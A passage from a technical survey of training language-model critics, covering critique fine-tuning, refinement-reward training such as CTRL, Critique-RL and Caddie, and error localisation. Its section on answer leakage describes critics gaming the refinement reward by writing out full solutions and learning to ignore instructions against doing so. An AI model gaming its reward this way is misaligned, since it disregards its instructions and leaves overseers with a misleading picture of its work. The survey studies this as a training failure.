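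GPT-4 Turbo wrote the critiques for the first stage of training. In the second stage, the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 critic criticised its own solutions, with GPT-4 Turbo as a fallback when repeated attempts failed. After training on the data from both stages, the model solved 91.7% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, up from 89.6%, and 57.6% of MATH500 problems, up from 50.4%. Revision then added 1.6 points on GSM8K but only 0.2 on MATH500, although the procedure allowed up to eight rounds and eight restarts. Using the critic to discard solutions before a majority vote worked better on MATH500, where accuracy with 512 samples rose from 65.4% to 68.4%.

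Training the critic to explain its labels helped it detect wrong solutions. A version trained to label steps without explaining them caught 35.9% of wrong solutions on MATH500, while the full critic caught 73.7%. The full critic also raised more false alarms, with 66% of its rejections correct, compared with 80% for the label-only version.

### Inserted errors and natural errors

A developer who inserts an error into a correct output knows where the error is without having to search for it. Yang and colleagues compared training on inserted errors with training on natural ones. Their critic reads a table, a question and part of another model's response, and judges whether the response miscites or omits a table value. It returns only a verdict, so the comparison tests only error detection.

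They trained two versions of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Critic-4B learned from responses that Qwen3-8B had written to questions about Wikipedia tables, with labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used 2,000 of them for fine-tuning and 5,712 for reinforcement learning. Critic-4B-Synthetic got its examples of errors from four rules:

- Replace a value with another from the same column.
- Replace a value with another from the same row.
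- Delete the row that contains the value from the table.
- Remove one row from a response that lists them all.

The test set held 3,600 natural response segments from three models and three datasets, and half of the segments contained errors. The untrained model had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 69.5%, and Critic-4B reached 78.2%, improving on all nine pairs of model and dataset. Critic-4B-Synthetic improved most on segments from a model or dataset used in its training. Its performance declined on financial tables and on responses from Llama 4 Scout, which, unlike the other two models, doesn't reason at length before answering.

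Yang and colleagues suspect that the synthetic critic learned quirks of the inserted errors. Their filter may have contributed, because it kept an inserted error only if the error changed the answer when Qwen3-8B tried the question again, and natural errors are often harmless. Qwen3-8B still reached the right answer in 47% of its responses with a misread or missing value on the Wikipedia tables, and in 57% on the financial ones.

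The bug-insertion result in the SCRIT comparison is consistent with this, since the critic trained on inserted bugs corrected fewer solutions than the untrained model. The inserted bugs were repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. (OpenAI had people insert the bugs for its code reviewer CriticGPT, which may avoid this repetition.) A critic's results on such bugs can overstate how well it catches real errors. As an invented example, suppose a critic catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 30% of misread conditions. If nine in ten inserted errors are slips and the rest are misread conditions, it catches 84% of them. If only three in ten of the generator's real errors are slips, it catches 48% of those.

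It is less clear whether the natural errors must come from the model the critic will later judge. Tang and colleagues limited the SCRIT data to solutions from one model at a time, and the location score stayed between 39.2 and 40.9 for every model they tried. The *Critic-CoT* results suggest a bigger effect. After the first training stage alone, which used solutions from a general instruction-following model, the critic caught 93.7% of its own wrong answers on MATH500, but over a third of its rejections were false alarms, and revision lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 41.2%. After the second stage, which added the critic's own solutions, revision no longer lowered accuracy. The mismatch between the training errors and the critic's own errors is only one possible cause, because the first-stage critic caused no such drop on GSM8K and the second stage also added more data.

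### What learning to criticise does for a model's own answers

*Critic-CoT*'s model got better at solving problems even before it used any critique. Other researchers have made this improvement the main purpose of the training. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o criticise 50,000 answers to questions from educational websites. Over half the answers were wrong. They fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on the critiques and compared them with models fine-tuned on 50,000 answers. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

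| Training examples | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers that GPT-4o approved | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Answers that GPT-4o wrote | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Models trained on critiques scored 3.5 to 10.4 points higher than models trained on the best set of answers. Length explains little of this difference, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2% when trained on critiques about as long as ordinary answers. About 20% of the 50 critiques that the researchers inspected contained inaccuracies. Training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o mini led to a score of 52.0%, only slightly higher than training on answers written by GPT-4o.

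When Wang and colleagues had the trained models criticise and revise their own answers, the models did consistently worse than when they answered directly, because they missed real errors and rejected correct solutions. An improvement in a model's answers after critique training is therefore poor evidence that its critiques have improved.

The benefit also depends on the model. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter long-reasoning model on the same short GPT-4o critiques, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. They then had the model write long critiques of its own solutions and kept those that agreed with the answer key. Training on these critiques raised accuracy to 60.2%, compared with 57.9% for training on an equal number of its own correct solutions. Over four benchmarks, training on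 self-written critiques beat training on correct solutions by 2.6 points for this model, 1.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Wang and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model as a critic of another model that had solved 7 of the 30 AIME problems. Before fine-tuning, its critiques led to one answer being changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. After fine-tuning, they led to four wrong answers being corrected and one right answer being lost, for a total of 10 right. This was an improvement, but the sample was small. The critic could also solve about 18 of the 30 problems by itself, so asking it for a fresh answer would have worked better than asking it for a critique.

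*Beyond Corrected Actions* (October 2026) makes the clearest attempt to separate critiques from corrections. Zeng and colleagues trained agents on multi-turn tasks, either serving airline and retail customers or shopping in a simulated online store. In their method, CAFT, the agent first attempts the training tasks. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviews each action and, where it finds a mistake, writes a short critique and a corrected action. Fine-tuning leaves the mistake in the context, adds a message saying that the last action was wrong, and trains the agent to produce the critique followed by the correction. At test time, the agent works without the expert or any critiques.

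The comparison used the same attempts and expert judgements, and changed only what the agent learned to write after a mistake. The table shows average task success across four models and two environments.

| What the agent learns to write | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 |
| Corrected action, with the mistake removed from the context | 51.2 |
| Corrected action, with the mistake left in | 52.5 |
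| Critique only | 57.4 |
| Critique, then corrected action | 59.5 |

Training on critiques plus corrected actions beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight settings, though the agents trained on both also learned from more text. The average gain was 8.4 points, or 5.6 without the 27.3-point gain of one small model on the shopping tasks. Critiques alone also beat corrections alone in every setting. This doesn't quite show that explanation matters more than the right action, because a critique such as "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color" makes the right action fairly obvious. In *Critic-CoT*'s ablation on mathematics, the combination was also best, but corrected solutions alone beat critiques alone. MATH500 accuracy was 52.8% after training only on critiques, 55.4% after training only on corrected solutions, and 57.6% after training on both.

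Critique training may also be a good starting point for reinforcement learning of the agent itself. Zeng and colleagues ran 300 steps of GRPO on three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model: the original, one trained with CAFT, and one trained to imitate the expert's complete attempts. The CAFT version finished about 5 points ahead on new customer-service tasks. The imitation-trained version earned more reward during GRPO than the original but did no better on new tasks.

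## Rewarding the critic when the revised answer is right

Example critiques show a critic what a good critique looks like, but they don't account for whether the generator can use the advice. The refinement reward does, because it scores a critique by the revision that follows.

### The training loop

One training step usually runs as follows:

1. The generator answers a question. It is frozen, meaning that its parameters never change while the critic trains.
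2. The critic reads the question and the answer, and writes several different critiques of that one answer.
3. The generator reads each critique separately and writes a revision.
4. A checker compares each revision with the answer key, or runs its tests. The result is the critique's reward.
5. The update makes critiques with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

When the generator is frozen, any lasting rise in reward has to come from the critic. Training also requires only the generator's text, so a developer can train a critic for a model available only through a company's interface.

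Akyürek and colleagues (2023) built an early form of this loop in *RL4F*. They used GPT-3 as the generator and T5-large, a model less than a two-hundredth of its size, as the critic. They fine-tuned the critic on example critiques and then trained it with PPO. Two of their tasks, planning everyday activities and summarising passages, have no single right answer, so they rewarded the critic for the word overlap between the revision and a reference text. For the third task, sorting words alphabetically, they rewarded the critic for how close the revised list was to the sorted one.

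GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at the first attempt. Critiques from the fine-tuned critic lowered this to 38.9%, probably because its training examples described artificially inserted errors that GPT-3 rarely makes. After reinforcement learning, the critic's advice raised accuracy to 66.1%, but the fixed instruction "Improve the answer." did almost as well, at 65.9%. Correct critiques raised accuracy to 75.9%, so GPT-3 could benefit from good critiques, but the critic was not yet producing many. The critic did better on planning, where the overlap score was 15.8 with the fixed instruction, 19.4 with the fine-tuned critic and 22.1 after reinforcement learning, though critiques written by people reached 40.7.

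### Why the reward is noisy

The reward depends on two sampled texts, the critique and the revision, and the critic controls only one of them. Let q(c) be the probability that the generator revises correctly after reading critique c. With one revision per critique, the variance of the reward among critiques of the same answer has two parts:

variance of reward = variance of q(c) + average of q(c)(1 − q(c)).

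The reward's variance comes partly from differences between the critiques and partly from luck in the revisions. Suppose half the critiques of a program lead to a correct revision 40% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Overall, 30% of revisions are correct, so if the reward is 1 for a correct revision and 0 otherwise, its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The difference in quality between the critiques accounts for 0.01 of that, or about 5%. If the critic writes one critique of each kind, the better one gets the higher reward in 32% of cases, the worse one does in 12%, and they tie in the rest.

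A developer can reduce the effect of luck by averaging over m revisions of each critique, which divides the second part by m. Tang and colleagues used eight in *RefCritic*. But more revisions take more computation and may not be worth it. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, compared one continuation per critique with five. Five gave smoother progress late in training but about the same final performance.

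Group comparison removes a different source of variation, the difficulty of the problem. A useless critique of an easy problem may earn a reward of 0.9 on average, and an excellent critique of a hard one 0.1, so training on raw rewards would often reinforce the useless critique. Subtracting the group mean compares each critique only with others of the same answer, which also discounts repairs that the generator would have made anyway. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) points out that a good final response does not show that the critique caused the improvement. Group comparison corrects for this only on average, so an individual critique can still earn credit for a lucky revision.

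PPO's value network should in principle remove the same variation by predicting how hard each problem is. Xie and colleagues think it failed in their experiments because a critique's quality depends on the whole text. Its accuracy, completeness and constructiveness depend on one another, and the network could not learn which parts had earned the reward.

### CTRL: from execution hints to refinement rewards

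Xie and colleagues call their method CTRL. The critic and the generator both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, and only the critic is trained further. The training set contains 18,820 programming problems with tests.

First, the researchers create example critiques. They run each program on its tests and convert the outcome into a hint for the model that writes the critique:

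- If the program passes every test, the hint calls it correct and recommends brief positive feedback.
- If it fails every test, the hint recommends advising a fresh start.
- If it fails some tests, the hint gives the input, the expected output and the actual output.
- If it crashes, the hint gives the error and the code that raised it.

The researchers prompt the critique writer to reason about the hint without mentioning it, and they discard critiques that refer to it. They then fine-tune the critic to write the same critiques without seeing the hints. In the reinforcement learning stage, the generator writes four programs for each problem, the critic writes eight critiques of each program, and the generator revises the program once for each critique. A critique receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all tests and 0 otherwise.

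The table shows the results on CodeContests. As before, the repair rate is a share of the initially wrong programs and the damage rate is a share of the initially right ones, whereas the paper reports both as shares of all programs.

| Critic | Accuracy after revision (%) | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36 | 2.5 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 5.3 | 26 |
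| CTRL, fine-tuning only | 8.36 | 3.8 | 38 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 5.1 | 11 |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24 | 10.0 | 11 |

Fine-tuning raised the F1 score of the critic's verdicts, averaged over passing and failing programs, from 61.2 to 68.6, but did not change the accuracy of the revised programs. Reinforcement learning then raised that accuracy by 3.4 points and the F1 score by only 0.5. So the critic seems to have learned something from the refinement reward that the F1 score does not measure.

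Of that 3.4-point improvement, 2.2 points came from spoiling fewer correct programs and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. The trained critic repaired slightly fewer programs than GPT-4o did, and beat it only because it spoiled far fewer. The estimates of how often critics spoil correct programs rest on little data, though, because the generator solved only about 13 of the 165 CodeContests test problems at the first attempt. Over the paper's five runs, the trained critic spoiled about 7 correct programs out of 65, and the fine-tuned one about 25.

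Although training used only one round of revision, accuracy continued to rise with further rounds, reaching 14.18% after two and 15.15% after three. These results don't show whether using the same computation for fresh attempts would raise accuracy more.

The critic also helped a generator it had not trained with. The next table gives accuracy on three benchmarks after five rounds. LiveCodeBench contains recent competition problems, and MBPP+ contains short, basic problems.

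| Generator and critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Coder**, no critic | 7.88 | 30.54 | 77.83 |
| Untrained critic | 9.21 | 29.64 | 76.03 |
| GPT-4o critic | 12.48 | 32.86 | 74.60 |
| CTRL critic | 16.24 | 33.39 | 78.68 |
| **GPT-4o**, no critic | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 |
| Untrained critic | 19.52 | 35.54 | 76.08 |
| GPT-4o critic | 20.61 | 35.18 | 76.61 |
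| CTRL critic | 25.45 | 34.11 | 77.94 |

With GPT-4o as generator, the trained critic raised accuracy on CodeContests from 20.61% to 25.45%, while GPT-4o's own critiques did not raise it. This is good evidence that a critic can help a stronger model, but the improvement is mostly confined to that benchmark. On MBPP+, the trained critic changed accuracy by less than a point, although the other critics lowered it. On LiveCodeBench with GPT-4o as generator, it did worse than the same model before critic training.

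On LiveCodeBench, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs that timed out also rose from 10.54% on the first attempt to 16.61% after revision with the trained critic, but fell to 8.93% with GPT-4o's critiques. The trained critic tends to recommend rewriting a program rather than editing it. On CodeContests, the average similarity between the original and revised code was 0.31 with the trained critic, compared with 0.48 when the untrained model criticised its own work. One critique in the paper suggests how rewriting can slow a program down. The original program scans the input twice and adds the two counts of substrings, which gives the wrong total. The critic advises checking every possible substring with nested loops, which is correct but much slower on long inputs.

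### Timid and aggressive critics

In CTRL, the reward does not depend on the verdict. Xi and colleagues studied what this omission does to a critic in *Critique-RL*. They used Qwen2.5-3B for both roles on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, after fine-tuning the generator to follow critiques, and tried three rewards. In the notation used above, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards are:

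- R_refine = z(y′), which is 1 whenever the revision is right.
- R_Δ = z(y′) − z(y), which is 1 for a repair, −1 for damage and 0 if nothing changes.
- R_correction, which is 1 for a repair, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

R_refine and R_Δ both produced overly cautious critics. Damage fell during training, but repairs barely increased because the critics encouraged the generator to keep its answers. R_correction produced an aggressive critic, which increased repairs but did not reduce damage. Each reward made the critic better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other.

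The similar results from R_refine and R_Δ are unsurprising. The two rewards differ by z(y), which is the same for every critique of a given answer. If all critiques in a group concern the same answer, subtracting the group mean cancels z(y), and both rewards give exactly the same advantages. Relative to the group, R_Δ therefore penalises damage no more heavily than R_refine does, although it appears to.

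A simple calculation shows why these rewards push critics in opposite directions. Suppose the critic thinks an answer is right with probability p. If it approves the answer, the generator keeps it. If it rejects the answer, a right answer survives with probability s and a wrong one becomes right with probability t. Under R_refine, approval earns p on average and rejection earns ps + (1 − p)t. Rejection therefore pays only if

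p < t / (t + 1 − s).

With s = 0.6 and t = 0.2, the threshold is 0.33, so the critic should object only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the answer is wrong. R_correction multiplies the loss from damage by 0.2, which raises the threshold to 0.71. The critic should then reject even an answer that it thinks is 70% likely to be right.

| Reward | Reject if the chance that the answer is right is below |
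|---|---|
| R_refine or R_Δ | 0.33 |
| R_correction | 0.71 |
| R_refine + 0.2 × R_verdict | 0.40 |
| R_refine + 0.9 × R_verdict | 0.46 |

On this account, rarely objecting is a sensible policy under R_refine for a critic that judges poorly, because R_refine measures only final accuracy. But a critic that rarely objects gets little practice at explaining errors. Adding a verdict reward moves the threshold for objecting towards one half. It also directly rewards the critic for judging accurately, and better judgement makes objecting less risky.

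### Critique-RL's two stages

Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages of 500 steps each. Stage I uses only the verdict reward. Stage II maximises

R_refine + β₁ R_verdict − β₂ KL,

where KL measures how far the critic has drifted from its Stage I version. (The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in the description of the experiments and 0.9 in an appendix.) *RefCritic* uses a similar order, but it pays the refinement reward only for wrong answers that the critic has rejected. Each update compares a critique's reward with the average of the others for the same input, so it needs no value network.

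The table shows percentage accuracy after one revision, with Qwen2.5-7B as both critic and generator. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions. The CTRL row comes from a version that Xi and colleagues trained on the same mathematical data, not from the programming critic described above. Retroformer also rewards the critic for the generator's success, but trains it with PPO.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Verdict accuracy on MATH |
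|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.84 | 78.77 | 59.45 | 67.59 |
| Retroformer | 52.34 | 80.82 | 63.39 | 68.03 |
| CTRL | 53.86 | 81.35 | 64.96 | 71.42 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 87.72 | 65.75 | 85.20 |

On MATH, the fine-tuned critic improved results by 6.1 points. Training on the refinement reward alone added 2.0 points to this, while the two-stage method added 6.6. Ablations with the 3-billion-parameter model help explain the difference.

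| Training of the 3B critic | MATH | Verdict accuracy on MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2 | 66.5 | 46.5 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.5 |
| Stage I only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 |
| Stage II only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 |
| Both stages, no verdict reward or KL in Stage II | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Both stages, R_Δ in Stage II | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 |
| Both stages, R_correction in Stage II | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 |
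| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 |

Stage I improved verdict accuracy on MATH by 12 points but final accuracy by less than 2, so better verdicts alone evidently leave many errors unrepaired. Stage II alone, which uses both rewards from the beginning, came within a point of the full method on MATH. Combining the rewards therefore seems to matter more than the order in which training introduces them. If Stage II drops the verdict reward and the KL term, verdict accuracy falls below its Stage I level.

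The smaller differences may be chance. R_refine and R_Δ should be nearly equivalent, yet they differ by 2.8 points on AQuA, or seven of its 254 test questions. The full method's advantage may also come partly from longer training. It trains for twice as many steps as either stage alone, and there is no single-stage run of equal length to compare it with. Repeating both stages raised MATH accuracy from 48.6% to 51.0%, so the critic had not finished improving.

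Xi and colleagues also used an answer key to decide which answers needed revision, so that they could test how useful the critiques were separately from how well the critic told right answers from wrong ones. With the 7B model on MATH, accuracy was 55.7% with the fine-tuned critic, 57.6% with CTRL and 63.1% with Critique-RL. If no right answers were changed to wrong ones, these figures correspond to repairing 18%, 22% and 32% of the wrong answers. Much of Critique-RL's advantage therefore comes from repairing more wrong answers. Its better verdicts may still contribute, because a critic that wrongly approves an answer gives the generator no reason to change it.

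Successful repairs usually follow sensible critiques. GPT-4o, with access to reference solutions, reviewed 600 critiques that had led to successful repairs. It found the verdict right in 96.2% of them and rated 93.3% as high quality. About one in fifteen of these repairs followed a lower-quality critique, which the refinement reward would have reinforced anyway. The method in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) addresses this by keeping a critique as a training example only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

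The two-stage remedy works less well on hard problems. The researchers also trained a 7B critic on 30,000 general reasoning problems and paired it with a generator that solved 6.67% of AIME 2025. The fine-tuned critic's verdict accuracy was also 6.67%, the score it would get by approving every answer. Critique-RL raised this to 30.1%, but rejecting every answer would have scored 93%, so the critic must still have approved at least about two-thirds of the wrong answers. Final accuracy rose to 8.5%.

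The improvements were uneven with stronger generators. A 7B critic raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 80.3%. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, it raised a 7B reasoning model's accuracy from 21.6% to 30.4%, but the critic trained only with supervised fine-tuning raised it to 29.8%.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) applies the same order of training outside mathematics, to a critic that reads a web page's source code and predicts which requirements the page fails to meet. The critic's verdict reward measures accuracy on failed and satisfied requirements separately, which makes it harder to score well by approving everything.

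### When the critic hands over the answer

As the egg example showed, a critique that only states the right answer gets the full refinement reward. A critic can exploit this by solving the problem itself and writing out the solution for the generator to copy, which is called answer leakage.

Polezhaev and colleagues explain why training favours it. Good advice still leaves the generator with work to do, so some revisions fail and the average reward R is below 1. A complete, correct solution that the generator always copies earns exactly 1. Within a group of critiques, the solution's advantage exceeds that of the advice by

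(1 − R) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If helpful advice succeeds seven times in eight and σ is 0.4, the solution leads by 0.31. Each update then shifts some probability from advice to solutions. Wrong solutions earn 0 and become less probable, so the critic is in effect training to solve problems. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic on step-by-step mathematics, it increasingly wrote solutions that the generator could follow directly. This started after a few hundred steps.

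Leaking the answer in a critique can raise accuracy, but it defeats much of the purpose of a critic. If the generator copies the answer, final accuracy depends on how well the critic solves problems, so a small critic can do little to help a stronger generator. A person who reads the critique learns what the critic thinks the answer is, but not what was wrong with the original reasoning. Leakage also makes results hard to interpret, because a second solver can produce the same improvement as a good explanation. Xi and colleagues, whose critic and generator start from the same model and work on self-contained mathematics, do not report how often their critiques contain the answer.

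Developers use several safeguards:

- **Instructions.** The prompt for CTRL's critic forbids direct solutions. Polezhaev and colleagues tell their critic not to complete the task or list a full sequence of actions.
- **Filtering.** *RefCritic*'s developers removed example critiques that might give the solution away.
- **Format and length.** Polezhaev and colleagues require a section of analysis and a section of advice, with a limit of 512 tokens. A critique that breaks the format earns −1, and the generator never sees it.
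- **Choice of task.** If the solution depends on information that nobody has looked up yet, the critic cannot write it out in advance.

None of the first three safeguards changes the critic's incentive to leak the answer. A prompt instruction has no effect on the reward, so training can teach the critic to ignore it. Filtering affects only the starting point, and a format check cannot distinguish advice from an answer placed in the advice section. A length limit still allows short solutions. The choice of task does reduce the incentive, though Polezhaev and colleagues warn that using tools does not remove it completely. Neither they nor Xie and colleagues measure how much each safeguard reduces leakage.

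### Advisors for agents

In October 2026, Polezhaev and colleagues published Caddie, a method that applies the refinement reward to agents, which work through a task by taking actions and reading the results. The critic comments on an attempt in progress instead of a finished answer, so the researchers also call it an advisor.

During training, a frozen agent starts a task and pauses at a random step. The critic reads the attempt so far and writes 16 critiques. The researchers add each critique to a separate copy of the unfinished attempt. The agent then continues each copy, and whether it succeeds or fails determines that critique's reward. The critic gets no example critiques, no reward for its verdicts and no labels for individual steps. At test time, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

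The agent and critic started as the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. MuSiQue questions require the agent to combine several facts, which it finds either in 20 supplied passages or in Wikipedia. ALFWorld is a text-based simulation in which the agent carries out household tasks. Kimi K3 is a much larger model.

| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
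|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| Untrained Kimi K3 | 29.1 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Caddie | 46.9 | 21.1 | 49.7 |

The untrained 4B critic is a useful control because it gives the agent the same opportunities to pause and ask for advice. It improved success by less than two points on the supplied passages, while the trained critic improved it by 25 points. Training the agent directly on the same task worked slightly better, at 49.7%. The two methods can also be combined. A new critic trained with the improved agent raised that agent's success to 63.6%, compared with 51.7% for the critic trained with the original agent, so a critic may need retraining after its generator improves.

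The timing of advice also matters. When the researchers fixed the step at which the agent received advice, instead of letting it choose, success on the supplied passages was 17.8% for advice at step 3 and 30.9% for advice at step 4. The agent did worse with advice at step 3 than with no advice.

The small critic also helped larger agents it had not encountered in training, though the benefit varied greatly with the setting. On the supplied passages, it raised success from 28.4% to 41.6% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 46.6% to 55.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 38.6% to 51.0% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3's own untrained critiques lowered its success to 30.2%. With Wikipedia search, the improvements were 0.8, 0.8 and 6.2 points, and the two smaller ones are well within the margin of error.

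The researchers then tested both MuSiQue critics on tasks unlike those used in training: DeepDive, which requires web research, and the retail and airline customer-service tasks of the τ³ benchmark.

| Agent and critic | DeepDive | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B**, no critic | 27.0 | 44.7 | 31.3 |
| Trained with supplied passages | 29.1 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Trained with Wikipedia | 34.4 | 48.8 | 36.9 |
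| **Qwen3.8-27B**, no critic | 48.8 | 50.3 | 74.4 |
| Untrained Kimi K3 | 41.8 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| Trained with supplied passages | 44.5 | 59.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with Wikipedia | 49.8 | 58.1 | 78.1 |

The critic trained with Wikipedia search improved the average in all six cases. The one trained with supplied passages improved it in five, but lowered the larger agent's success on DeepDive by more than four points. These tests are small, with 64, 40 and 20 tasks respectively, each attempted eight times. The paper's error margins for them reflect only variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, so they probably understate the uncertainty about new tasks.

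On DeepDive, the smaller agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence and gained most from the critic's suggestions about what to search for, while the larger one tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and gained most when the critic told it to stop and respond.

Some of this successful advice comes close to leakage. In one DeepDive example, the agent has already found the right paper, and the critic tells it to return the final answer and supplies the exact title. In a retail example, the critic names the function to call and the item number to enter. The critic took these details from the agent's history, so it judged what to do next rather than working out the solution itself. Still, the critic had instructions not to complete the task, and the reward gave it no incentive to follow them.

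## Training the critic to locate the error

A critique that identifies the wrong step still receives the refinement reward if the generator happens to fix its answer. To train a critic to identify the right step, developers need solutions labeled to show where they go wrong. They also have to decide which step or steps to label, because an error can begin at one step, become apparent at another and make several more wrong.

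### Which step counts

Consider a longer egg problem: "A shop receives 6 boxes of 12 eggs. It sells 10 eggs in the morning and 20 in the afternoon. How many are left?" The right answer is 42, but the generator writes:

1. The shop has 12 eggs, packed in 6 boxes.
2. After the morning, 12 − 10 = 2 eggs are left.
3. After the afternoon, 2 − 20 = −18 eggs are left.
4. A shop can't have fewer than zero eggs, so the answer is 0.

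In step 1, the generator misread the question. A reader can easily miss this because its wording is almost the same as the question's. The error becomes obvious only in step 3, when the number of eggs turns negative.

A critic that has to name the first wrong step should answer step 1. One that has to name every wrong step should answer steps 1 and 4, and perhaps also 2 and 3, which subtract correctly but from a wrong number. One that has to name the cause of the failure should also answer step 1, but the cause is not always the first wrong step. If the generator had corrected its misreading in step 2 and then made a new mistake in step 3, step 1 would still be the first wrong step, but step 3 would have caused the wrong answer.

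Zheng and colleagues had annotators mark the first wrong step in *ProcessBench* because annotators can't easily judge whether a later step is correct when it follows validly from a false premise. Most later work does the same.

The choice matters more for agents, which often recover from mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. In 14% of the runs, the agent made a mistake but solved the task anyway. In another 23%, it failed without any single decisive mistake, so there was no first mistake to label. When there is one, more mistakes tend to follow. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one.

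### Where an error begins and where it appears

A critic that reads from the top and stops at the first suspicious step might well stop at step 3 of the egg solution. In September 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, described a procedure called PRO for tracing such an error back to its origin. PRO involves no training. A general language model carries it out by answering a series of prompts:

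1. The model checks whether the question and the earlier steps support each step, and whether that step gives a valid basis for the next one.
2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks again.
3. The earliest failure that remains marks where the error appears.
4. The model lists up to five steps where the error may have begun, rewrites each one, and checks whether the new version fits the steps around it.
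5. It uses these results to choose the most likely origin.

In one example, the question is what damaged the islet cells of a ten-year-old boy with diabetes who needs daily insulin. Step 2 of the solution makes an unsupported causal claim, while steps 3 and 4 describe the immune system plausibly. Step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is plainly wrong because beta cells produce insulin. GoV, a method that checks the steps in order, located the error at step 5, while PRO located it at step 2.

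On school arithmetic problems from *ProcessBench*, tracing errors back made little difference. PRO's F1 score was between 0.2 points lower and 1.1 points higher than GoV's, depending on the model. On medical solutions, PRO scored 2 to 20 points higher. On an artificial addition task, it did about 1 point worse on the shortest problems but 10 points better on the longest, which is consistent with longer chains leaving more room between an error's origin and its appearance. But the medical and addition errors were artificial. PRO also raised more false alarms than GoV on the medical solutions with all four models.

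### Where the labels come from

Human annotation is the most direct source of location labels, but even experts find errors hard to locate. The *ProcessBench* annotators had doctoral-level training, yet they hesitated so often that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions being labeled because too few annotators agreed. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the error-free ones but only 47.8% of those with an error. Experts have also labeled errors in mathematical proofs this way.

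A stronger model can supply labels more cheaply, but strong models also disagree. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models to find the first wrong step in the same solutions. All three chose the same step in 51% of cases, and their choices fell within one step of each other in 74%. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models can still fail to locate the error in a mathematical solution when given a reference solution.

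Rollouts provide step labels without a judge. A generator continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Zheng and colleagues object that the labels depend on which generator writes the continuations, and that a continuation can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Chance adds further labeling errors. Suppose a step is labeled correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. On a hard problem where continuations from a valid step succeed 10% of the time, all eight fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, and the valid step is labeled wrong. If the generator recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, at least one continuation succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34, and the wrong step is labeled correct.

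*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses neither step labels nor rollouts. After each step t, the model estimates the probability pₜ that the solution so far contains an error. Only the final answer has a label. The method assumes that a solution is only as sound as its weakest step, so the probability that the whole solution contains an error should be about equal to the highest pₜ.

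Training that maximum to match the final-answer label failed. The last estimate already covers the whole solution, so the model learned to judge only there and gave trivial values for the earlier steps. Jia and colleagues therefore use a weighted average,

P = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) ÷ Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

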